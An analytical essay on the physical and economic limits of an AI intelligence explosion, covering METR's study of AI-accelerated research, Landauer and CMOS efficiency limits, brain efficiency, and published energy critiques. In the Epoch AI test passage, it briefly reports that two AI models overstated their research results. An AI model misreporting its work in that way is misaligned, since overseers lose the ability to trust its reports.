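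The 0.7 should not be treated as a measurement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also doubted an earlier, smaller claim, calling it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were making its staff work as if they were four times as fast. If labor rose about 6.5-fold, a σ of 1 fits the 2.8. If labor rose less, either σ is higher or extra research compute made up the difference.

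METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. That counts against a σ near zero combined with an immediate shortage of experiments. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. The finding also covers a company that was still adding compute, so a σ below 1 might not have started to limit progress yet.

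The study is even weaker evidence about r. A single large increase in labor could speed up progress even if each further improvement is getting much harder. METR reported no strong diminishing returns, which makes a very low r less likely. Estimating r would require a record of cumulative research effort and software efficiency, separated from the growth in compute.

METR saw some of that information, but the public can't. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and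 could help other developers go faster.

### Can AI systems supply the research?

All the estimates of r above come from research done mainly by people, so they apply to an intelligence explosion only if AI systems can do the same kind of work. Two smaller experiments from 2026 tested this more directly.

METR's expenditure-horizon test used the NanoGPT fast-training contest described earlier. The contest fixes the hardware, so all the progress comes from software. Human contestants have achieved at least 4.5 doublings in training speed in roughly two years, or about one every five months, which is close to Eth and Davidson's figure for language models.

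If further gains didn't get harder, doubling the speed again would take about 70 gains of 1%, or 1,100 hours of human work at METR's estimated rate. The gains almost certainly would get harder, but METR's estimate covers only one point in the contest's history, so it doesn't show how quickly the difficulty is rising. The contest produced large gains on fixed hardware, but it doesn't give a value for r.

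METR's cost estimate implies that $10,000 of human work would have improved speed by about 4%, but the best AI agent, with a budget of up to $10,000, improved it by only about 1.5%. The budget paid for both thinking and experiments, so we can't separate the effect of σ from that of weak ideas. Still, the result suggests that a growth model should not yet treat a dollar of AI research as equal to a dollar of human research on a problem that people have already worked on heavily.

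Epoch AI's October 2026 article *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports a harder test, in which AI models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently discovered and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

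The test concerns the assumption that software progress turns the same chips into more researchers as capable as the people they replace. On this task, more copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would have supplied more attempts, but not necessarily the missing idea. This assumption comes before questions about σ or diminishing returns. The test doesn't measure σ, which concerns how well labor replaces compute once the labor is good enough. It also doesn't show that improvements are running out, since people had just found one.

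## How far are computers from the physical limit on computing per joule?

We can get more work from each joule by improving software or by raising hardware efficiency, η. Chip efficiency has improved for decades, but physics limits how far it can rise in any ordinary kind of computer.

### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. A box that holds a single gas molecule can illustrate why. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means ending with a 0 whatever the box held before. One way to do this is to push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

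The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and V is the volume. If the volume starts at V₀ and the temperature stays constant, halving the volume takes this much work:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V₀/2 to V₀, = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat, about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin (27°C).

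No device can beat this limit on average. Erasing a bit turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least that much. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin makes the limit a hundred times lower, but a refrigerator uses at least as much energy as this saves to pump the heat out into a room at 300 kelvin.

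One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. The 100-megawatt example cluster could erase no more than 3.5 × 10^28 bits per second.

### Computing without erasing

The limit applies to losing information, which not every computing step does. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always reveals its input. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from three pairs of inputs, so an ordinary AND gate loses information.

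Reversible computing uses only steps that can run backwards. In a simple example from *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026), a computer copies data into blank memory by flipping each blank bit whose matching data bit is a 1. Repeating this step undoes the copy, so no information is lost, and in principle the copying can give off as little heat as we like.

They also point out two drawbacks. First, blank memory is a resource, and a computer that reuses its memory has to blank it again each time. Running the program backwards could do this, but it roughly doubles the number of steps. Second, the heat approaches zero only as the time taken approaches infinity.

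The second catch is that reversible computing is hard at useful speeds, because it saves energy by charging wires gradually. Charging a wire suddenly wastes as much energy as the wire stores. Charging it gradually wastes less, in inverse proportion to the time taken. A chip running at a hundredth of its normal speed could waste a hundredth as much energy per operation, but matching the original output would take a hundred such chips. Real transistors also leak current between operations, which offsets some of the savings.

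*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) leaves reversible designs out of its estimates because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to keep the signals synchronized.

### From one bit to one operation

An arithmetic operation has to erase more than one bit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, a translation of a 2018 paper) estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers erases between N and N log N bits. For 16-bit numbers that is 16 to 64 bits, which takes at least 4.6 × 10^-20 to 1.8 × 10^-19 joules. The table compares these minimums with real hardware.

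| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of the one-bit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| 16-bit operation, theoretical minimum | 4.6 × 10^-20 to 1.8 × 10^-19 | 16 to 64 |
| Switching one transistor (2017 figure) | about 10^-17 | about 3,500 |
| 16-bit operation on an Nvidia B200 (2024) | 4.4 × 10^-13 | about 150 million |
| 16-bit operation on an Nvidia H100 (2022) | 7 × 10^-13 | about 250 million |

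The transistor figure comes from Takahashi and the B200 figure from *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a study of the cost of storing AI-generated content. A single switch uses at most 10,000 times the energy set by the physical limit, but a B200 uses as much energy per operation as about 44,000 such switches. Some of that energy goes to control circuits and much of it to wires. According to Ho and colleagues, wires probably now use more of a chip's energy than transistors do.

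These are also best-case figures, because they assume the numbers are already on the chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that reading one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes more than 100 times as much energy as one H100 operation, so a chip approaches its peak efficiency only if it uses each fetched number many times.

This problem is getting worse because computing speed is growing faster than memory speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.4 years, while the rate at which chips can read from memory took more than three years to double.

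### How fast is chip efficiency improving?

Epoch AI measured a 40% yearly improvement in efficiency, which doubles it about every two years. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, the energy per 16-bit operation falls by 31% a year, so efficiency doubles every 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found doubling times of 1.4 to 5.2 years, depending on the number format. Nvidia has favored the short formats that AI uses, and 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need, has improved most slowly.

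The energy efficiency of supercomputers has also improved more slowly than under Koomey's law, the older trend in which computing per joule doubled every 18 months. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient supercomputer performed 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years.

Some of the recent gains came from shorter number formats and can't be repeated. Energy per operation has fallen by 42% a year when each chip is measured at its shortest format, but the newest chips already calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are only two halvings away from a single bit.

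Measurements of whole systems can show faster progress than measurements of chips alone. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) found that Nvidia's newest racks ran a DeepSeek model with 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. That figure includes gains from networking and software, so we can't attribute all of it to a rise in η.

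### How many doublings are left?

Ho and colleagues estimated a ceiling for CMOS chips, the standard kind, by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance × voltage²)

For a 4-bit operation, they assumed 30 to 3,000 switches, at 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules each. The figure of 30 is for a bare multiplying circuit of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The figure of 3,000 allows for control circuits. They also assumed that voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, and that wires could get shorter as transistors shrink.

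Sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplying circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency and 130 times the B200's. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five in each direction.

The next table starts from the B200 in 2024 and assumes that efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year.

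| Ceiling on 16-bit operations per joule | Gain over the B200 | Doublings left | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 26-fold | 4.7 | 2034 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 130-fold | 7.0 | 2038 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 650-fold | 9.3 | 2043 |
| Landauer limit, 64 bits erased per operation | 2.4 million-fold | 21 | 2068 |
| Landauer limit, 16 bits erased per operation | 9.6 million-fold | 23 | 2072 |

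Chips would reach the central CMOS estimate in about 2035 if their energy efficiency doubled every 1.6 years, which is roughly the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic.

An intelligence explosion could use up these doublings sooner, but it couldn't add to them without a different kind of hardware. At the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, the 100-megawatt cluster would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 57 minutes instead of twelve days. At the Landauer limit, with 64 bits erased per operation, the run would take a fifth of a second. Most of the improvement that physics allows is therefore beyond the reach of conventional chips, and nobody has shown how to build a fast, general-purpose computer that could achieve it.

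The ceiling also affects how far the cost of computing can fall. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculated that running it for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. Even if such chips became free, computing would be only about 11 times cheaper. Any larger saving would need cheaper electricity or more operations per joule.

### How does the brain compare?

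The human brain runs on about 12 to 20 watts, but estimates of how much it computes vary widely. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 operations per second at its synapses, the connections between neurons. He thinks a computer would need perhaps 10^16 ordinary operations per second to do equivalent work, because a chip processes every connection, while most synapses are idle at any moment. Takahashi also uses 10^16, and *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) gives 10^18.

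| Brain operations per second | Per joule, at 20 watts | Brain's advantage over a B200 | CMOS ceiling relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | 2 times | 940 times better |
| 10^16 | 5 × 10^14 | 220 times | 9 times better |
| 10^18 | 5 × 10^16 | 22,000 times | 11 times worse |

The last column uses the ceiling for 4-bit operations because Ho and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's precision are similar to that. If the brain uses 12 watts, its efficiency would be 1.7 times as high in every row.

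If the middle row is right, B200s need 4.4 kilowatts to match the brain's computing, and the best possible CMOS chip would need about two watts. If the first row is right, chips are already almost as energy-efficient as the brain, and if the last row is right, conventional chips will never be that efficient.

The Landauer limit rules out some very high estimates of how much the brain computes. A brain that performed 10^22 irreversible operations per second on 20 watts would perform 5 × 10^20 per joule, which is more than the limit allows even if each operation erased only one bit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist, called this kind of argument a strong concern for anyone who thinks the brain computes much more than the limit allows. But he expected estimates based on Landauer's principle to be much too high, because a neuron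 uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

### Is the brain nearly optimal?

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (late 2021) that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fiber before they can fire again. He concluded that an AI system could in principle be much more computationally efficient than a brain.

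His figure of half a million is reasonable as a comparison with Landauer's limit, because it falls between two estimates of the brain's energy use relative to that limit. If an 8-bit operation erases 8 to 24 bits, following Takahashi's formula, a 20-watt brain uses about 30,000 to 90,000 times the minimum energy if it performs 10^16 operations per second, and 3 to 9 million times the minimum if it performs 10^14.

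Cannell argued the opposite in *Brain Efficiency*. If the brain were a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, then an AI system that matched it could expect perhaps two decades' worth of further hardware progress, which an intelligence explosion might compress into a short time. If the brain is already close to the limit, matching it uses up most of the possible improvement, and a rapid leap beyond it on similar energy is implausible. His case that the brain is close to the limit has three main steps:

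1. **Reliability.** The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules). Cannell calculates that a switch working at that energy would be wrong almost half the time, and that reliable switching takes about one electronvolt.
2. **Wires.** A signal has to pay this cost again for every nanometer it travels, so the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
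3. **Synapses.** A synapse works with continuously varying signals, and 8-bit precision would take about 100,000 charged particles per operation. That adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

The minimum totals between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, so by his figures the brain uses five to 50 times the minimum.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a post by the blogger DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit may need one electronvolt to store, but a computer can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to use continuously varying signals, and a digital 8-bit multiplication needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's version. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data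 any distance without using energy.

The objection to the wire estimate is the easiest to check with real equipment. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which announces the winners of a contest to test Cannell's physics, analyzes an ordinary coaxial cable. Over 100 meters, a one-watt signal loses 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits per second. The heat loss is about 0.06 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimeter, well under a hundredth of the minimum Cannell proposed.

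The example shows that the proposed minimum is not a law of physics, but it doesn't show that chips could match such a cable, which is far too thick for a chip. The physicist Steven Byrnes, another winner, objected to treating a wire as a row of separate bits. The voltage along a short wire rises everywhere at almost the same time, so there is no chain of copies that must release heat. The contest's organizer had given a talk on Cannell's view, but became much more skeptical of it.

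Cannell replied to DaemonicSigil that he had meant the limits of conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. With that change, the two sides disagree much less about physics. The brain is almost certainly far from the Landauer limit, as the physicist Jess Riedel also concluded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), but it could still be close to what conventional hardware can achieve. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^16 operations per second, the central estimate of the CMOS limit is only nine times better. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million would then be correct about thermodynamics but would greatly overstate what foreseeable hardware could achieve.

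### Would an efficient brain prevent a leap?

Even if Cannell is right that no practical hardware can compute much more per joule than the brain, his conclusion about AI still depends on how much power an AI system can use and how much its software can improve.

An AI system can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, an earlier post by Cannell, objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. At the brain's efficiency, 100 megawatts would run five million brains. If all of that power went to B200s running at their peak rate, they would supply as much computing as about 23,000 brains at 10^16 operations per second each. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized network from memory 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. If each copy had to do this separately, 100 megawatts would run only about 330 copies. Existing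 data centers could therefore far exceed one brain's computing without any gain in η.

Cannell replied that adding hardware takes time. He estimated that all the world's high-end AI chips could together perform about 10^26 operations a day, and that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 operations. If each improved successor needed ten times as much training as the last, a system that controlled every chip could still produce only a few generations in a week.

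The stock of chips has grown since then. If all the AI data centers at the end of 2025 had used H100s at their peak rate, they could have performed about 1.5 × 10^27 operations a day. But if each generation needs ten times as much computation as the last, 15 times as much hardware allows only about one more generation in the same time. This is a good argument against an explosion that takes hours and needs a larger training run at every step, but a much weaker one against an explosion that takes a year.

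Cannell calculates that a brain-like computer drawing 10 watts would need about 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. As in Chalmers's Manhattan Project example, running faster takes more power but not more energy for the same work.

The software part of the argument is the weakest, and Cannell himself called it "softer and less quantitative". He argued that evolution and human researchers have both settled on neural networks, so there is unlikely to be a vastly better method left to discover. He also compared AI to video games, where programmers quickly learned to use nearly all of each new console's capacity.

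That comparison does not fit recent AI research well. Entrants in the NanoGPT contest, for example, made training more than 20 times as fast on the same hardware. Neural networks may well be the right general approach and still leave room for large improvements in how developers train and run them.

### Can physics limit intelligence per joule?

A physical limit on intelligence per joule would need a definition of intelligence in physical units. Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures, both in bits per joule. The first, "epiplexity" per joule, measures learning. It counts the new information that a system stores about the structure of its surroundings:

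learning efficiency = new bits of structure learned / energy used

The second, "empowerment" per joule, measures control. A system that can reliably steer its surroundings into any of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of empowerment, because 2^3 is 8.

For the first measure, they prove an upper limit of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule at room temperature. The proof assumes that the system reuses its memory and that its entropy doesn't change from one round to the next. If a system could get blank memory without using energy, it could learn any number of bits while releasing almost no heat, as in the copying example.

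Takahashi and Hayashi suggest measuring how much better one model compresses text than another, because outside controlled tests nobody knows exactly which facts make up the "structure" of the world. They compare the 410-million-parameter and one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The larger model uses 2.98 bits per token instead of 3.44, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

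That score is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the theoretical limit, but the comparison means little because the score depends on the size of the test. If the test used a trillion tokens instead of a billion, the same two models would score 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that their numbers depend on such conventions and suit comparisons made under the same rules.

Their framework also helps explain diminishing returns. If reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15, as in the 2022 scaling law described earlier, using ten times as much compute cuts the improvement in loss from each extra joule by a factor of about 14. They attribute this to algorithms and engineering, because today's training is far from the thermodynamic limit.

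Neither measure shows how useful a bit is. A system could spend the same energy learning a million bits about a carpet's pattern as it would learning a million bits about how to train a better AI system. Takahashi and Hayashi accept that learning a lot of structure doesn't guarantee success at any goal.

The usefulness of an operation also varies. Suppose a computer looks for one name in an alphabetical list of a billion. Checking the names in order takes 500 million comparisons on average. Starting in the middle and discarding half the remaining names each time takes about 30. The second method needs about 17 million times fewer comparisons, and each one uses the same energy on the same chip.

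Mathematicians can prove that no comparison-based method can do this task with many fewer than 30 comparisons. Nobody has proved a similar minimum for designing an AI system, so although the Landauer limit caps the number of irreversible operations per joule, it sets no known cap on how much research those operations can accomplish.

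## Do the published energy critiques succeed?

Three published critiques argue that energy limits will prevent an intelligence explosion or even rule out superintelligence. Each depends on its own claim about how capability scales with energy, so each has to meet the same standard as the arguments it criticizes.

### A few more points for ten times the power

*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post by the LessWrong user hippke, tries to make the hidden assumptions behind the singularity explicit. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly everything people can.) The post has two main premises:

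1. **Computing has a minimum energy price.** hippke assumes that reversible computing is impractical, so the Landauer limit applies, and arrives at a cost of about one euro per 10^22 operations.
2. **Intelligence grows less than proportionally with compute.** Getting the same result in half the time takes more than twice the energy, because some steps must wait for others and because faster chips waste more power. Extra copies of a system also bring less than proportional gains, just as nine women can't produce a baby in one month.

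hippke gave the first premise a probability of 90% and the second about 80%, and expected algorithms to stop improving at some point. In the post's example, an AI system has an intelligence of 200 points and draws one kilowatt, and a few more points cost ten times the power. Growth would therefore probably break down before a singularity.

Even if the first premise is true, it hardly restricts anything. At one euro per 10^22 operations, the electricity for a recent frontier training run would cost €10,000, and the 10^28 operations that Forethought assumes for the first AI system able to automate AI research would cost €1 million. One commenter rightly objected that the price reflects current technology, and gave the price less than a 1% chance of being a fundamental limit. If electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, hippke's price implies about 5.6 × 10^14 operations per joule. That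 is roughly twice the central estimate of what conventional chips can reach, but at least 10,000 times below the Landauer limit.

The second premise matters more, but "less than proportionally" can describe very different curves. The table starts from Hippke's system, with 200 points at one kilowatt.

| Assumed rule | Score at 10 kilowatts | Score at 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Score grows as power^0.9 | 1,590 | about 100,000 |
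| Score grows as the square root of power | 632 | 6,325 |
| Score grows as power^0.1 | 252 | 399 |
| Five points for each tenfold increase | 205 | 215 |

All four rules satisfy the premise, but the example matches only the last one. hippke's reasons, which concern speed and teamwork, make an exponent of 1 unlikely, and this counts against reading (a). But they don't establish what the exponent is, and the post's argument depends on something close to a logarithm.

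The choice of scale adds to the problem. If the points are IQ points, a score of 200 would be rarer than one person in ten billion, so nobody has measured what a gain from 200 to 205 would mean. One commenter agreed that language models improve less than proportionally with size, but pointed out that usefulness can grow more than proportionally. Gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, but a human is far more than twice as useful economically.

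Another commenter questioned whether hippke's premises support the conclusion that growth would break down before a singularity. The premises imply only that it breaks down at some point, which is true of anything in a finite universe. For this commenter, ten doublings beyond human intelligence in a week would count as a singularity even if progress then stopped. Under the square-root rule, ten doublings need about a million times the power, which would take hippke's system from one kilowatt to about one gigawatt. A very large data center could supply that. Under the last rule in the table, no realistic supply would be enough.

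### What does it cost to train a brain?

In another reply, a commenter pointed out that the brains of people with extremely high IQs use about three megawatt-hours by the age of 20. The commenter argued that physics therefore can't require more energy than that to train such a mind. The energy figure is about right, since a 17-watt brain uses 2.98 megawatt-hours in 20 years. The commenter's price of at most $30 is too low because it assumes electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, but at ten cents the energy would still cost only $300. A frontier training run uses about 9,000 times as much energy as the brain does in those 20 years, even on the idealized chips described at the start.

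A counter-reply called the calculation invalid because a child starts with about 700 megabytes of information in its DNA, which evolution spent millions of years and a great deal of energy producing. Nobody knows how much of an adult's intelligence comes from that inheritance and how much from 20 years of learning. The first commenter answered that writing 700 megabytes into memory takes only about six picojoules at the physical limit. Evolution may have spent many exajoules (10^18 joules each) finding the right 700 megabytes, but that doesn't change the minimum energy an intelligent system needs.

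Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. The brain shows that physics allows a very capable mind to learn on little energy. But an intelligence explosion also has to find better designs, and the six picojoules are only the energy for writing down a design that someone already has. For a rough estimate of the energy used in evolution's search, suppose that 10,000 hominids used 100 watts each for five million years. They would have used about 160 exajoules, as much as all the world's AI data centers would use in 170 years at their end-of-2025 capacity.

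That comparison doesn't set a minimum either. Evolution used most of the energy to keep animals alive and, unlike engineers, could not plan ahead. Developers also need to find each improvement only once and can then copy it with almost no further energy. So the three megawatt-hours are good evidence that existing AI is far from any physical limit on learning, but they don't show how much energy it would take to close the gap.

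### The Erasi equation

Hippke's post gives no total for the energy a superintelligence would need. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculated one with what they call the Erasi equation, short for "Energy Requirement of Artificial Superintelligence":

E = E_brain × f × G × s

- E_brain is the power of a human brain, which they put at 12 watts.
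- f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains.
- G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to match.
- s is how far it has to surpass them. They chose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's.

Stiefel and Coggan put f at 2.7 × 10^13. If the system has to surpass only one person, so that G is 1, the result is 12 × 2.7 × 10^13 × 3, or 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. If it has to surpass all eight billion people, the result is 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's total output. They concluded that superintelligence is highly unlikely on present kinds of hardware.

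The equation assumes that energy needs rise in proportion to capability, which is reading (a) and a more generous assumption than Hippke's. The enormous totals come from f, which stays fixed, so the equation accounts for better chips or software only if someone enters a smaller value for f.

### Where does f come from?

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second of activity in ten million neurons took a supercomputer about eight hours at 270 kilowatts, or 7.8 × 10^9 joules. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one second of human thought would take 7.8 × 10^13 joules. The brain uses 12 joules in that second, so the ratio is about 6.5 × 10^12, roughly a quarter of the published figure.

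The error is in an intermediate step. Stiefel and Coggan compared 2.7 gigawatts for the simulated human brain with 12 watts for the real one and gave the ratio as 9 × 10^8, but it is 2.25 × 10^8. They then multiplied by 30,000 because the simulation ran 30,000 times slower than real time. With the corrected f, surpassing one person takes 2.3 × 10^14 watts and surpassing everyone takes 1.9 × 10^24. Both totals are still far out of reach, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) repeats the conclusion without revising the estimate.

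The more serious problem is that f measures the energy needed to imitate neurons in detail, which can be far higher than the energy needed to do what the neurons achieve. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would also take vastly more energy per sum than the calculator uses, but that would not show that computers need that much energy to do arithmetic.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agreed that a machine need not copy the brain's structure but insisted that it must do the same amount of computation, just as a car and an ox do the same work when they pull a cart. However, the amount of computation a problem needs depends on the algorithm, as the energy needed to pull a cart depends on its wheels.

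The Landauer limit also shows that the simulation does far more computing than the brain. By the paper's figures, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4.4 × 10^23 operations per second. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the minimum power required would be about 100 times the brain's 12 watts. The brain therefore can't be performing that many irreversible operations, and most of the simulation's arithmetic must be overhead from imitating the brain.

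The paper allows that a less detailed imitation might be a thousand times more efficient. With the corrected f, a system that surpassed one person would then still need 230 gigawatts, more than seven times the capacity of all AI data centers at the end of 2025. Larger savings would have to come from "clever codes", which the paper rules out because it doesn't regard clever algorithms as truly intelligent. In effect, it assumes that software efficiency can't rise very far.

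### The same equation with real tasks

Since f is a ratio to the brain's power, E_brain cancels out, leaving the power a computer needs to do one person's work, multiplied by G and s. In 2023 there was little public data on how much energy AI systems use per task, but now there is more.

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues found in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including energy for idle machines and cooling. OpenAI has reported 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, and Microsoft has reported 0.31 for a median prompt. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses such figures only as rough checks, because outsiders don't know exactly what each company counted.

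*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) adjusts 134 published estimates of AI energy use to a common basis. On that basis, a short chat answer takes 0.34 watt-hours, an answer from a reasoning model takes 4.7, and a task for a coding agent takes about 150. The chat figure is the most reliable, because five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure comes mostly from one modeling study, and *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives roughly 10 to 21 watt-hours for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The coding figure relies on analysts' calculations from token counts.

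A higher figure for agents comes from the South Korean university KAIST. According to Finance.ua's *ИИ-агенты потребляют в 136 раз больше энергии на запрос, чем чат-боты*, an agent running on a 70-billion-parameter model used 348 watt-hours per request. Its processors were idle up to 54.5% of the time while waiting for other tools.

The next table shows the results of the Erasi equation for these figures, with s still at 3. The human times are assumptions, and the one for the KAIST agent is deliberately short. For an intelligence explosion, AI has to outperform the people who design it, not all of humanity, so the table also includes a group of 10,000 researchers.

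| Task | AI energy | Time for a person | Power to surpass one person | 10,000 researchers | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 10 minutes | 6 W | 61 kW | 49 GW |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 30 minutes | 28 W | 280 kW | 230 GW |
| Coding-agent task | 150 Wh | 1 hour | 450 W | 4.5 MW | 3.6 TW |
| KAIST agent request | 348 Wh | 10 minutes | 6.3 kW | 63 MW | 50 TW |
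| Simulated human thought (corrected) | 21.6 GWh | 1 second | 230 TW | 2.3 × 10^18 W | 1.9 × 10^24 W |

For one person, the coding-agent figure is about 500 billion times lower than the corrected simulation figure. To surpass all of humanity threefold, coding agents would need slightly more than the world's average electricity use, about 3.2 terawatts by the International Energy Agency figures that Bahi cites. But the 10,000 researchers would need less than a twentieth of the example cluster's 100 megawatts.

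The recalculation refutes the paper's claim that its estimate is a lower bound, but it doesn't prove that superintelligence would need little energy. The numbers leave out training and failed attempts, and they cover only tasks that AI systems can already do. The energy needed for a task that no system can do yet is unknown, and AI systems that outperformed the best researchers at everything might use much more energy per task.

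The equation's implications for existing AI are just as implausible. Ritchie estimates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, or roughly 16 gigawatts on average. At the corrected rate of 78 terawatts per human brain, that power would support about one five-thousandth of a human brain, or a fifth of a mouse's. Yet publicly available models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a day. If Stiefel and Coggan were right about how much computation intelligence requires, no data center could run such a model.

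### Dettmers's argument from hardware

The third critique comes from Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who developed methods for running AI models with shorter numbers. He isn't skeptical about present AI, and he later disclosed that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of his critique, mostly from his own dictated remarks. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, made four main claims:

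- **Linear progress needs exponential resources.** New ideas in a mature field are mostly refinements of old ones, and extra resources get in one another's way. In physics, ever more expensive experiments have brought less and less new knowledge.
- **Chips have nearly stopped improving.** Performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-off features such as faster memory and shorter number formats.
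- **Software has little left to give.** The Transformer is close to physically optimal, and running large models efficiently is largely a solved problem.
- **Scaling has one or two years left.** Better chips used to offset the exponential cost of progress. Without them, further scaling soon becomes physically infeasible.

He concluded that a superintelligence could fill gaps in existing capabilities but could not set off runaway growth.

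The first claim amounts to saying that capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds one point of capability. A gain of ten points then takes 1,024 times as much effective compute. If chips improve by 40% a year for ten years, they supply a factor of 29, which leaves a factor of about 35 for power and software. If chips stop improving, power and software have to supply the full factor of 1,024.

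Dettmers doesn't say what unit progress is linear in, and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. A logarithmic curve also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because capability would still accelerate if AI research on fixed hardware made the doublings arrive faster and faster.

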